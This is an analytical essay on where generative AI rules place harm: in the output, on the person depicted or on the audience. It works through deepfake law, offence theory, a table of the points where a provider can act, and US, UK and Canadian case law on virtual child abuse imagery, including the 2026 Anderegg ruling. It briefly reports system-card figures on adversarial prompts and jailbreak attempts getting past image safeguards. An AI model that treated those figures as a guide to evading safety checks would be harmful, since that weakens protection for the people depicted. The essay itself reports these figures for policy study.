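# Where generative AI policy places the harm: the output, the person depicted or the audience

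## Three places a harm can sit, and where a generative system can act on it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video at a user's request. Legislatures, courts, social media platforms and the companies that build these systems all forbid some of what the systems could produce, such as sexual images of children or fake recordings of politicians. The bans overlap a good deal, which can hide the different harms they are meant to prevent. A lawmaker who wants to ban a fake video because it misleads voters has some reason to accept it with a clear notice, but a notice doesn't help if the objection is that the video uses a woman's face without her permission.

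The harm may lie in the artifact, meaning the generated text, image, audio or video, regardless of who it shows or who sees it. It may fall on the depicted person, a real and identifiable individual whose face, body, voice or name appears in the output. Or it may fall on the audience, which is everyone who sees the output, including the user who asked for it. A rule is artifact-based, person-based or audience-based depending on where it places the harm, and many rules combine these types.

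Deepfake law illustrates this mixing. A deepfake is realistic synthetic or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, identifies two key considerations for regulating them: whether the person shown authorised the fake, and whether it deceives the public. American statutes treat these considerations differently. Pennsylvania's criminal offence covers a forged likeness (the face, voice or other features by which people recognise someone) only if it would probably fool a reasonable person. Tennessee's law ties liability to authorisation, regardless of deception. New York limited liability for digital replicas of dead people to deceptive ones until December 2025, when it dropped that condition and in effect moved the rule's focus from the audience to the person depicted. Rothman also counts harms to relatives and to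 people with a financial stake in the person shown, but these mostly follow from the use of the likeness.

### The mayor and the envelope

One way to find out where someone places a harm is to take away a possible victim and see whether the objection survives. That gives a question for each kind of change:

- Would the harm remain if nobody but the requester saw the output?
- Would it remain if the person shown were invented or had consented?
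- Would it remain if every viewer knew the output was synthetic?

If keeping the output private removes the harm, the harm depended on other viewers, either on what they believe or on how they then treat the person shown. If the harm disappears when the person is invented or consents, it was a harm to that person. If it disappears when viewers know the output is generated, it came from deception. A harm in the output itself can only be inferred from what remains after all three changes, which makes it the hardest kind to establish.

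Suppose a photorealistic picture shows a named mayor accepting an envelope of cash from a builder, which never happened, and someone posts it in a local discussion group. The picture harms both the residents, who come to believe something false about their government, and the mayor, who loses her good name and perhaps her job.

If the mayor is invented, with a face and name that belong to nobody, the picture cannot ruin anyone's reputation. Residents who take it for a photograph will still believe a falsehood about how some town is run, so the harm to the audience is smaller but does not disappear. If the real mayor instead agrees to the picture for an anti-corruption course, she has no complaint about the use of her face. But if the picture circulates outside the course, it will mislead residents just as before, and damage her as well.

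A clear satire label may not stop viewers from concluding that the mayor took money, even though it leaves them no grounds to think so. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a very similar case in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They made a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe, with one actor's face swapped onto another's body. Before watching, 75 participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53% judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the 100 people who watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. Believing the warning made almost no difference, as 54% of the 52 participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

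In a second experiment, warnings reduced the share of participants who found Carter guilty because of the video, from 86.5% with no warning to 47% with a specific one. Participants had nothing else to go on, Carter did not exist, and the question invited a verdict, so some of them may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the framing of the task could explain part of the effect. A "deepfake" flag is also not quite the same as a satire label. But a study of fake videos of politicians, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, had a similar result. Fact-checks lowered belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A label therefore probably helps the residents more than it helps the mayor.

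In the last version, the maker never shares the picture. No resident believes anything new, and the mayor's reputation is intact. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that at least some private fakes are wrong, though many people would say that nothing bad has happened. The paper starts from a case in earlier work by Öhman, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman under conditions that guarantee neither she nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Her welfare is untouched, so the act is innocent if wrongs are explained by harms. Kirkpatrick thinks it is a "bare wronging", like that of a trespasser who walks through your house and damages nothing, because the maker has taken the woman's authority over the uses of her own likeness.

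Kirkpatrick's thesis covers the mayor too, since it concerns any use of a person's biometric features as raw material for synthetic media. But the argument for it relies on the sexual case, where the subject becomes a prop for someone else's gratification, and an image of the mayor with an envelope of cash does not use her that way. Kirkpatrick also exempts artistic depiction and private imagining, so a pencil sketch of the mayor with the envelope would be acceptable and a generated photograph would not, even if no one else ever saw either. Readers who find that difference implausible will not be persuaded, and Kirkpatrick admits to a "genuine intuition stalemate" over private deepfakes.

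### Harm and offence

If the mayor is invented, the picture carries a label, and it never leaves the requester's computer, there is nothing left to object to, because a picture of a man with an envelope is not bad in itself. Some content, above all sexual images of imaginary children, still has critics under the same conditions. A rule against such content is artifact-based in the strict sense. Opponents say that such a rule protects nobody and only polices offence.

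Much of the vocabulary for that dispute comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg defended a version of this principle with a narrower idea of harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful conduct. Losing a match may badly set back a professional tennis player's interests, but it is not a harm in this sense because nobody has wronged her. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or embarrassment, and it need not set back a person's interests. Unlike Mill in his stated position, Feinberg allowed the criminal law to prevent serious offence as well as harm. He rejected legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality can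 justify banning it even if it neither harms nor offends anyone.

Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a 1973 chapter, also limits the offence principle with two conditions. The reaction must be one that almost anybody in the country could be expected to have, and people must have no reasonable way to avoid the experience. A nude passenger on a public bus meets both conditions. A pornographic book in a shop fails the second, because people who want it will not mind it and everyone else can leave it closed: "When an 'obscene' book sits on a shelf, who is there to be offended?" An image that only its requester sees fails the second condition even more clearly, since its entire audience asked for it.

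Some people are appalled merely to know that such images exist. In a passage from *Offense to Others* that MIT OpenCourseWare sets for discussion, Feinberg argues that anyone who wants to punish unwitnessed and harmless acts must either stretch the offence principle to cover distress at the mere idea of them or tacitly appeal to legal moralism.

Defenders of artifact-based rules can answer the charge of moralism in several ways. They can argue that making the material harms someone, which is true when an image records real abuse but not, or not in the same way, when a model invented the scene. They can argue that the material leads some viewers to hurt other people, but this claim about the audience needs evidence, and Feinberg thought in 1973 that reliable evidence linking obscenity to antisocial behaviour was extremely hard to find. Or they can accept the charge and deny that it defeats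 their position. Modern legal moralists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, treat an act's wrongness as a reason to ban it, but one that privacy or liberty may outweigh, so they are not committed to outlawing everything distasteful.

Moralists can also fairly ask why Feinberg, whose definition of harm already requires a wrong, gives no weight to a wrong without a harm. Kirkpatrick's undiscoverable deepfake is such a case. One could reply that control over one's own image is an interest and that the woman was therefore harmed, but philosophers disagree about what a person's interests include. Feinberg himself allowed, by the end of *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), that a liberal might have to accept a few exceptions.

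These ideas apply to AI policy only to a limited extent, for two reasons. First, Feinberg was writing about criminal punishment, and a company that declines to draw something isn't punishing anyone. It can refuse on grounds of taste that would be a poor basis for a law, though its users may still resent it. Second, the person making the request is part of the audience. A rule meant to protect users from what they ask for is paternalistic, and defenders of the harm principle disagree about paternalism. Mill and Feinberg reject it as a justification for coercing competent adults, while H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz accept it in some cases.

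### What a provider can act on, and with what information

The provider of a generative system can apply a rule at only a limited number of points, whatever the reason for the rule. These range from before anyone has typed a request to after strangers have seen the result.

| Point of action | What happens there | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider filters the material that the model learns from | Broad kinds of content | Any particular request, person or use |
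| Prompt check | A separate program screens the request | The user's words and uploaded pictures | Whether a claim of consent or satire is true |
| Refusal | The model itself declines the request | The conversation so far | The same, and where the output will go |
| Output classifier | A separate model checks the finished content against a policy before the user sees it | The content itself | Consent, and whether the event took place |
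| Provenance label | A visible notice or embedded record says that AI made or altered the content | The origin of the file | Whether the person shown agreed |
| Limits on sharing | The product restricts who can post or view the output | Accounts and viewers inside the product | Copies that travel elsewhere |
| Removal after complaint | The provider or a platform takes the content down | The complainant's own account | Private copies that nobody reports |

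OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a product that uses most of the technical measures. OpenAI filters the training data. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image model, a monitor then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and the same monitor inspects the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also adds C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to the images. It calls the check on requests an "upstream refusal", so "refusal" can also mean that a separate system declined a request before it reached the image model. Either kind of refusal can be an over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy should allow, such as an obvious cartoon of the mayor. Measuring over-refusal is a separate problem.

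An output classifier can detect the mayor's face, the envelope and the cash, but it can't tell from the pixels whether the mayor agreed to the picture or whether the bribe was real. This hardly matters under an artifact-based rule, which concerns only the content, but a person-based rule depends on the facts the classifier lacks. OpenAI's published tests partly reflect this difference. They report sexual content separately, and with prompts written to break the rules, 0.52% of attempts on the main model produced a violating image that the safeguards failed to stop. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a miscellaneous category that includes religious figures and jailbreak attempts, where the rate was 1.64%, so the figures don't show how well the system protects someone like the mayor.

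An image does not show whether the person depicted consented to it, so a system has to get that information elsewhere. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of clothed female classmates into synthetic nudes, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, cites this as a case that user-based controls cannot address, because the girls never used the app. It calls for a check on the depicted person's consent at the moment of generation. Removing particular faces from the training data would not have helped either, since the pupils supplied the photographs.

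OpenAI built one such check into Sora, its video app, which the company no longer offers. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, people could register their own likeness as a "character" and control its use. Such a register covers only the people who enrolled. The provider can treat everyone else as not having consented, which protects the mayor but blocks satire about her, or it can guess from the prompt. Sora also hosted its own videos, and OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists viewers' comments among the content its classifiers screened. Those comments provide information about the audience that a model does not receive if it only hands over a file.

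A provenance label informs viewers but does nothing for the person shown, whose face still appears without her consent. Labels can also do harm when they are wrong. When Clark and Lewandowsky put a deepfake warning on footage of the Carter confession, which was authentic within the study's story, the share of participants who found him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A mistaken label would similarly help a mayor who really had taken a bribe.

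A complaint adds information that the earlier checks lack. The mayor can say that she never agreed to the picture and that the meeting never took place, and a moderator can try to verify both, but by then the residents have seen the picture. No one will complain about a picture that never leaves its maker's computer, so anyone who shares Kirkpatrick's view of private deepfakes has to stop them at or before generation, when the provider knows least about consent.

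## Sexual images of children who do not exist: US courts from Ferber to Anderegg

Sexual images of imaginary children are the hardest case for an artifact-based rule, because no real person appears in them and their maker may be the only viewer. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit depictions of minors, which older statutes and judgments call child pornography. It is "virtual" when nobody used a real child to make it. American courts let governments punish almost any dealing with CSAM that shows a real child. Governments' power to punish dealings with virtual CSAM depends on whether the image is obscene and where its owner keeps it. In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied those distinctions to images from a generative model.

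### The home, and the child in front of the camera

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws that abridge the freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court has long held that it does not cover obscenity. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
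- The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This test depends largely on the work itself. Jurors ask whether their community would tolerate it, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that it hurt anybody.

Four years before *Miller*, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) limited what governments could do about obscenity. Police searching a house in Georgia had found three reels of obscene film, and the state convicted the owner of knowingly possessing them. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that states have broad power over obscenity but cannot punish a person for merely having it at home. Georgia had argued that it was entitled to protect the viewer's mind from the effects of the films. The Court replied that the government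 may not tell a person alone at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch". Supposed harm to a lone viewer who had chosen the film did not justify the conviction, a position close to Feinberg's point about the book on the shelf. In a footnote, however, the Court allowed that compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing some other kinds of material.

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold two films of young boys to an undercover officer. New York's highest court had struck down the statute he broke, partly because it covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reversed, making child pornography a separate category of unprotected speech that states could ban even if it was not obscene under the *Miller* test. It did so mainly because making the material abuses the children in it, circulating the permanent record adds to the harm, and sales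 give producers a motive to abuse more children. The Court also thought such performances had very little value. On this reasoning, a film with artistic merit is still unlawful because its merit does not reduce the harm to the child.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended the same reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court answered that Ohio was trying to destroy a market, on the theory that fewer buyers would mean fewer abused children, rather than to control his thoughts. It added that the pictures recorded the victims' abuse and that, according to some evidence, abusers used such pictures to seduce other children. After *Osborne*, *Stanley* still protected people who kept ordinary obscenity at home, but not those who kept CSAM there.

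### The 2002 ruling and the PROTECT Act

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated pictures. The ban covered production, distribution and possession, whether or not the image was obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the provision, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

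The government had to rely on *Ferber* because the Act did not include the *Miller* conditions and so could not be defended as an obscenity law. The Court read *Ferber* as a decision about how the material is made, not what it shows. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that virtual images are speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court in effect asked whether the harm in *Ferber* would remain if the person shown were invented, and found that it would not. It was also troubled by the Act's breadth, since the phrase "appears to be" could cover a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with young-looking adult actors.

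Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind", including computer-generated images, that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and states that the minor need not exist. Congress was again regulating the image itself, but this time it relied on obscenity, the one category based on the image itself that the Court had always accepted. The Act also kept a separate ban on computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but a defendant can avoid conviction under that ban by proving that no actual minor was involved.

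Prosecutors can use obscenity law against people who send or obtain fictional material. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving three anime images. Seaton objected that the images showed no real children. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and that a jury could reasonably find these images obscene. But the charge was receipt, and the opinion doesn't discuss *Stanley*. The Supreme Court had never decided whether someone can be punished for keeping at home an obscene image that shows no real child.

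### Anderegg: why only the possession charge fell

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline, the national reporting line for suspected child exploitation. The user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account and had said in messages that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and say they found hundreds of such images on his devices. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the Justice Department's announcement, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". That is wrong, or at least incomplete, as a statement of constitutional law. Prosecutors did not rely on it and charged Anderegg under the obscenity provision of the PROTECT Act.

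The indictment has four counts: producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under sixteen, and possessing at least one. Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the possession count under *Stanley*. The judge agreed but left the other three in place, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously affirmed the dismissal. Judge John Lee wrote in the opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), that the court had "some concerns" about the lines drawn in the earlier cases but was not free to redraw them.

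The government made two concessions at oral argument that strongly influenced the outcome of the appeal. It accepted that the images in the charges do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not directly apply. It also accepted that the possession count rested only on Anderegg's having the images at home, which made it very hard to argue that *Stanley* did not apply.

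The government tried to distinguish Anderegg's case from *Stanley* by pointing to interstate commerce. Federal law requires a link to it, and prosecutors planned to show that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. After *Stanley*, the Supreme Court held that there is no right to buy, import or transport obscenity. But the trial judge had observed that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the commerce requirement exists mainly to give Congress jurisdiction. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscenity involving adults. The Seventh Circuit answered that the holding depended on where the films were, regardless of what they showed.

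The other charges concern how Anderegg allegedly made the images and shared them. Nobody disputes that the government can punish sending obscene images to a child. The production charge is harder to assess because *Stanley* involved films that somebody else had made, whereas a person who runs an image model at home produces a picture and possesses it at the same moment. If the charge is sound, the right to keep the picture gives that person little protection, since they could still be prosecuted for making it. The Center for Online Safety and Liberty's *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025) argues that punishing private production comes even closer to punishing thought than punishing possession does. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide the question because the appeal was only about possession. The cases it cites as narrowing *Stanley* all involve moving or selling material,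 so they don't settle it either.

It is also unclear what counts as the home when a company stores the files. In a Wisconsin state case covered by WTAQ, the prosecution argued that a defendant's AI-generated images were not only in his home, because the police had learned of them through tips from Amazon, which could not have seen physical film kept there. If other courts accept that argument, *Anderegg* protects images generated and stored on a laptop, but perhaps not the same images from an online service. *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit case, also began with a company's report, but that report concerned images the user had sent to someone, and the government had agreed to argue the possession count solely on the basis of possession at home.

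### Four arguments for a ban that reaches into the home

Once *Stanley* applied, the government needed a compelling reason to override it. It offered four, none of which placed the harm in the image itself. The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), matches each reason to an argument that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002.

Offenders may groom children by showing them the images to draw them into sexual activity, in which case the harm falls on the child who sees the picture. Lee's opinion accepts that abusers use obscene images this way and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games mentioned in *Free Speech Coalition* (2002). But that case held that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might get hold of it, or because it makes some future crime more likely. The grooming argument is also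 weaker because the law can punish the showing directly, though the court doesn't dwell on this. One of the surviving counts against Anderegg is for sending the material to a minor.

The normalisation argument is that engaging with the images may make sex with children seem acceptable to the viewer, who then becomes a danger to real children. This argument is also about the audience, and it resembles Georgia's claim about protecting the mind, but adds a later victim. In 2002 the Court asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual material and abuse. That left room for new evidence, which the government had more than twenty years to find. Lee compares the government's new brief with its brief from 2002 and concludes that it merely restated the old arguments.

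In a footnote, the judges looked at some research themselves and called the results inconclusive. They cite a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9% of offenders sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure covers only people who were caught and sentenced, and it can't show whether the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the commission reported that most research then available had not found that viewing such material causes sex offences in people without other risk factors. In a 2009 study, Williams and colleagues could not tell whether fantasies encourage behaviour, replay past behaviour, or share a cause with it, such as sex drive. The commission's figures also cover federal child pornography offenders generally and don't isolate people who looked only at synthetic images, the group that matters for *Anderegg*.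 The footnote therefore gives the government little support, but it isn't evidence that virtual CSAM is harmless.

One argument for banning virtual CSAM is that a ban might shrink demand for the real kind. This argument places the harm on children who may be abused to make other images. The Supreme Court found it implausible in 2002, because if the two products were interchangeable, hardly any producer would risk prosecution for abusing children when computer images would sell as well. The Court's reasoning assumes that buyers do not care whether the abuse happened. Some might care a great deal, and synthetic images could then lead them towards real ones instead of replacing them, but the government would need evidence that buyers behave this way.

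As generated images get more realistic, prosecutors find it harder to prove that a picture shows an actual child, and investigators may spend time searching for victims who do not exist. The harm again falls on real children in other pictures, who get help late or not at all. In 2002 the Supreme Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. Lee notes that the technology has advanced since then but considers the argument "identical" to the one the Court rejected.

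The technology has strengthened this last argument most. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas warned that the government might one day be unable to prove that pictures showed real children, and might then have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had a similar worry. In a separate concurrence, Lee and Judge Joshua Kolar suggest that this may now be the case. They cite testimony from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, that AI-generated reports add to the burden on law enforcement. They also cite a warning from the group Enough Abuse that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated.

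But most of that evidence is about images in circulation. A picture that never leaves its maker's laptop does not add to the reports. It causes trouble once the police have seized the laptop for another reason and must work out which pictures show a child who needs help. That problem is serious but narrower than the volume of reports suggests, and a ban on distribution already addresses the images behind those reports. The warning about disguised photographs is more relevant to possession, since an owner could claim that real CSAM came from a model. The PROTECT Act's ban on indistinguishable images deals with that by making the defendant prove that no real child was involved, but in 2002 the Court had serious doubts about shifting that burden under the 1996 Act.

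### Who wants the Supreme Court to step in

The concurring judges asked for guidance from the Supreme Court "if an appropriate case should arise". Most of the ruling's critics fault the 2002 precedent rather than the panel. Hans von Spakovsky, of the conservative group Advancing American Freedom, says in KOTA's *Appeals court delivers unsettling ruling* (2026) that the judges "had no choice" but that technology may have overtaken the reasoning they had to apply. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 reasoning deserves another look because the justices could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM in such quantities. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to virtual material.

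Scale strengthens the argument about identifying victims. It strengthens the arguments about grooming and normalisation much less, because they depend on how an image affects a viewer. A larger number of images matters to those arguments only if more people see them, and the possession charge concerns images that nobody but the possessor need see.

Defenders of the ruling are concerned more with how broadly the word "obscene" could be applied than with Anderegg. The Center for Online Safety and Liberty points to a 2025 Texas law, SB 20, which made it a felony to possess obscene visual material that appears to depict a minor, including drawings and animation. The group fears that legislators will use the label against artists and queer and trans people. The *Miller* test is supposed to prevent that by protecting work of serious value, but people usually learn whether a jury sees that value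 only after being prosecuted. Under *Stanley*, private owners do not face that risk. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* had made the same objection to a state bill that applied the *Miller* test to possession.

The ruling has also had little practical effect on prosecutors so far. Anderegg still faces three charges, and the possession provision remains law because the court held it unconstitutional only as applied to him. Someone who downloads obscene virtual CSAM from another person can still face a receipt charge like Seaton's.

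ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had petitioned the Court or asked the full Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. A petition was ordinarily due by 23 November, ninety days after the judgment, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to sixty days, and a timely request for rehearing would restart the ninety-day period. The government's two concessions may make the case poorly suited to testing some of the newer arguments, especially those about real children in the data behind the images.

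### Altered photographs of real children

*Free Speech Coalition* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects "morphed" images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered by computer to look sexual. A separate provision of the 1996 Act covered these images, but nobody had challenged it, so the Court did not rule on it. The Court did remark that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to *Ferber*. KOTA overstates this remark by reporting that the Court held the images unprotected.

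Lower courts have followed that suggestion and generally allowed punishment for morphed images of real children. The wrong differs from the one in *Ferber* because the child need not have been abused to make the picture. The injury comes from using a recognisable person's face, much as with an adult deepfake. *Doe v. Boland*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2012, isolates that injury because the defendant had no sexual purpose. He was a lawyer who morphed stock photographs of two girls and showed the results in court to argue that viewers could not tell real CSAM from virtual. The girls' families sued, and the court upheld damages of $150,000 for each girl. The judges thought that the existence of the images could haunt the girls even if they never saw them.

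Generative models make morphing easy, and statutes have not always covered it. In a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025), prosecutors accused a young teenager of using an AI tool to combine the faces and clothed bodies of three classmates with synthetic nudity. Colorado's Supreme Court held that the state's child pornography law had not covered this until legislators amended it. The court was interpreting the statute's wording, so its ruling doesn't suggest that the classmates were unharmed or that the First Amendment protects the images.

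The result is a set of rules that depends on the child's existence, then on obscenity, and only then on location:

| Kind of image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the abuse of a real child | Punishable (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Innocent picture of a real child, made to look sexual | Generally punishable in lower courts | Generally punishable in lower courts |
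| Shows no real child, obscene | Punishable under the PROTECT Act, though critics dispute private making | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
| Shows no real child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

### Does abuse material in the training data supply a victim?

An image model learns from existing pictures, so a "virtual" image may still have real victims: the children in those pictures. The child-protection group PACT makes this argument in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, saying that AI-generated CSAM "is not created in a vacuum". If courts accept the argument, they could treat such images less as *Free Speech Coalition* did and more as *Ferber* did.

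In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to online images with captions, which developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel mainly searched for matches to digital fingerprints of known abuse images, because US law restricts even researchers from collecting and viewing the material. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped it identify. That same month, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version that Thiel had singled out, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These removals did not affect copies that people had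 already downloaded.

The finding shows harm to real children. Anyone who downloaded the pictures behind those links copied records of abuse, and under *Ferber*, circulating such records injures the child again. But that injury happened when developers assembled and copied the data, and it doesn't follow that every picture from the resulting model repeats it. The argument needs some link between the abuse photographs and the particular output, since otherwise a landscape from the same model would be as objectionable as a sexual image.

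Thiel wrote that the abuse images in the training data probably had some influence, but did not claim that they greatly improved a model's ability to produce CSAM beyond what it could do by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sexual activity. The confirmed entries made up well under one in a million of the dataset's entries. A model trained without any abuse images might still be able to make virtual CSAM, and the argument from training data would then offer no reason to ban what it made.

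The argument is much stronger when the output is directly connected to a particular child. Thiel worried that repeated copies of the same abuse images in the training data could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM online, reported in 2023 that offenders had adapted models with pictures of known victims to make new images of them. Those images show a recognisable child, so they belong with morphed images whatever else the training data contained. By contrast, the government had conceded that it could not link Anderegg's images to any actual child.

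Citing the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel on the dataset, Lee and Kolar instead suggest in their concurrence that a market for AI-generated CSAM could raise demand for real CSAM to train the models. This is *Osborne*'s market rationale, which doesn't require each picture to show a real victim. But LAION gathered its links automatically from the public web, and the Stanford finding doesn't show that anyone bought or commissioned abuse images for training. Evidence that people who adapt models seek out new abuse material would help the government far more. The concurring judges admit that the record in *Anderegg* was too limited to decide any of this, and the government had not raised it.

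Most of these distinctions have little effect on what a company that builds models should refuse. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private provider may decline to generate virtual CSAM even where a user could lawfully keep it. Major providers do decline, often with a matching rule for text. If the refusal depends on what the image shows, the system doesn't have to determine whether the child exists, but it still has to judge apparent age, which is difficult. A useful test checks both whether the system refuses sexual content with figures who look like minors and whether it wrongly refuses a medical diagram or a picture of a young-looking adult. But Anderegg allegedly ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, where no company could refuse his prompts. Filtering the training data is one of the few precautions a developer can take against such use, and it is worth doing for the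 sake of the children in the training photographs even if it does not prevent every virtual image.

### The UK and Canada: banning the image itself

Some other countries do not require a real victim. Section 62 of the UK's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image of a child", even at home and even if the child is imaginary. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show one of a list of sexual acts or focus mainly on a child's genital or anal region. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

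Pictures like Anderegg's would probably fall under an older and harsher law, the Protection of Children Act 1978. Since 1994 it has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, and the 2009 Act excludes them from its own offence. Section 62 therefore mostly covers drawings, cartoons and computer images that nobody would mistake for photographs. Police will not waste time searching for the child in a cartoon, so the 2009 offence cannot rest on the difficulty of telling real images from synthetic ones, an argument that mattered in the United States.

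It rests largely on the claim about normalisation. When the British government consulted on the offence in 2007, it said it knew of no specific research into whether these images led people to offend against children. It relied instead on the view of police and children's organisations that the images legitimise and reinforce dangerous attitudes. American courts had considered a similar claim, on similarly thin evidence, and found it insufficient. In the United States the government has to show a strong connection between speech and harm before it can punish the speech, while Parliament was willing to act on a plausible fear. The European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in the UK, also expressly lists the protection of morals among the grounds for limiting free expression. Not every such limit is lawful, but British legislators can rely on a ground that *Stanley* denied to Georgia.

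Canada's Supreme Court took a middle position in *R v Sharpe* (2001). The Canadian ban on possession covers pictures of a person who is, "or is depicted as being", under eighteen, and the Court held that this includes imaginary people. It required only a reasoned apprehension that the material could harm children, not scientific proof. The judges accepted that the material might encourage distorted beliefs, fuel fantasies that lead to offences, and help abusers groom victims. The US Supreme Court rejected similar arguments the following year.

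But the majority of the Canadian judges also thought that the law went too far into private life, so they created an exception for written or visual material that the accused created alone and keeps alone, solely for personal use. Another exception covers some private recordings of lawful sexual activity. Three judges would have upheld the ban without either exception. The first exception applies to making the material as well as possessing it, so Canada avoids the odd result that *Anderegg* leaves open, where a person may legally keep a picture that was illegal to create. But the exception is narrower than *Stanley* in that it does not protect someone who keeps a drawing by somebody else.

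The judges in *Sharpe* had diaries and sketches in mind. A person who types a request into an image model chooses the subject and may refine the result many times, but the model, trained on other people's pictures, supplies most of what appears on the screen. The judges had no reason in 2001 to decide whether that person has created the image "alone". If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may also hold a copy, in which case the user does not keep the image alone.

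## Sexual deepfakes of adults: laws against sharing, making and supplying the tool

Unlike the images in *Anderegg*, a sexual deepfake of an adult depicts a real person who can object. That makes the wrong easier to explain, but legislators still have to choose whether to punish the company that supplies the tool, the user who makes the picture or whoever posts it. American federal law mostly covers posting. The law of England and Wales now also covers making such a picture, even if the maker shows it to nobody, and since June 2026 it has covered supplying the tool.

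Lawyers group sexual deepfakes with authentic pictures as nonconsensual intimate images, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without their consent. Consent matters in all of these laws, but they differ on what the person must consent to.

### Sharing: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

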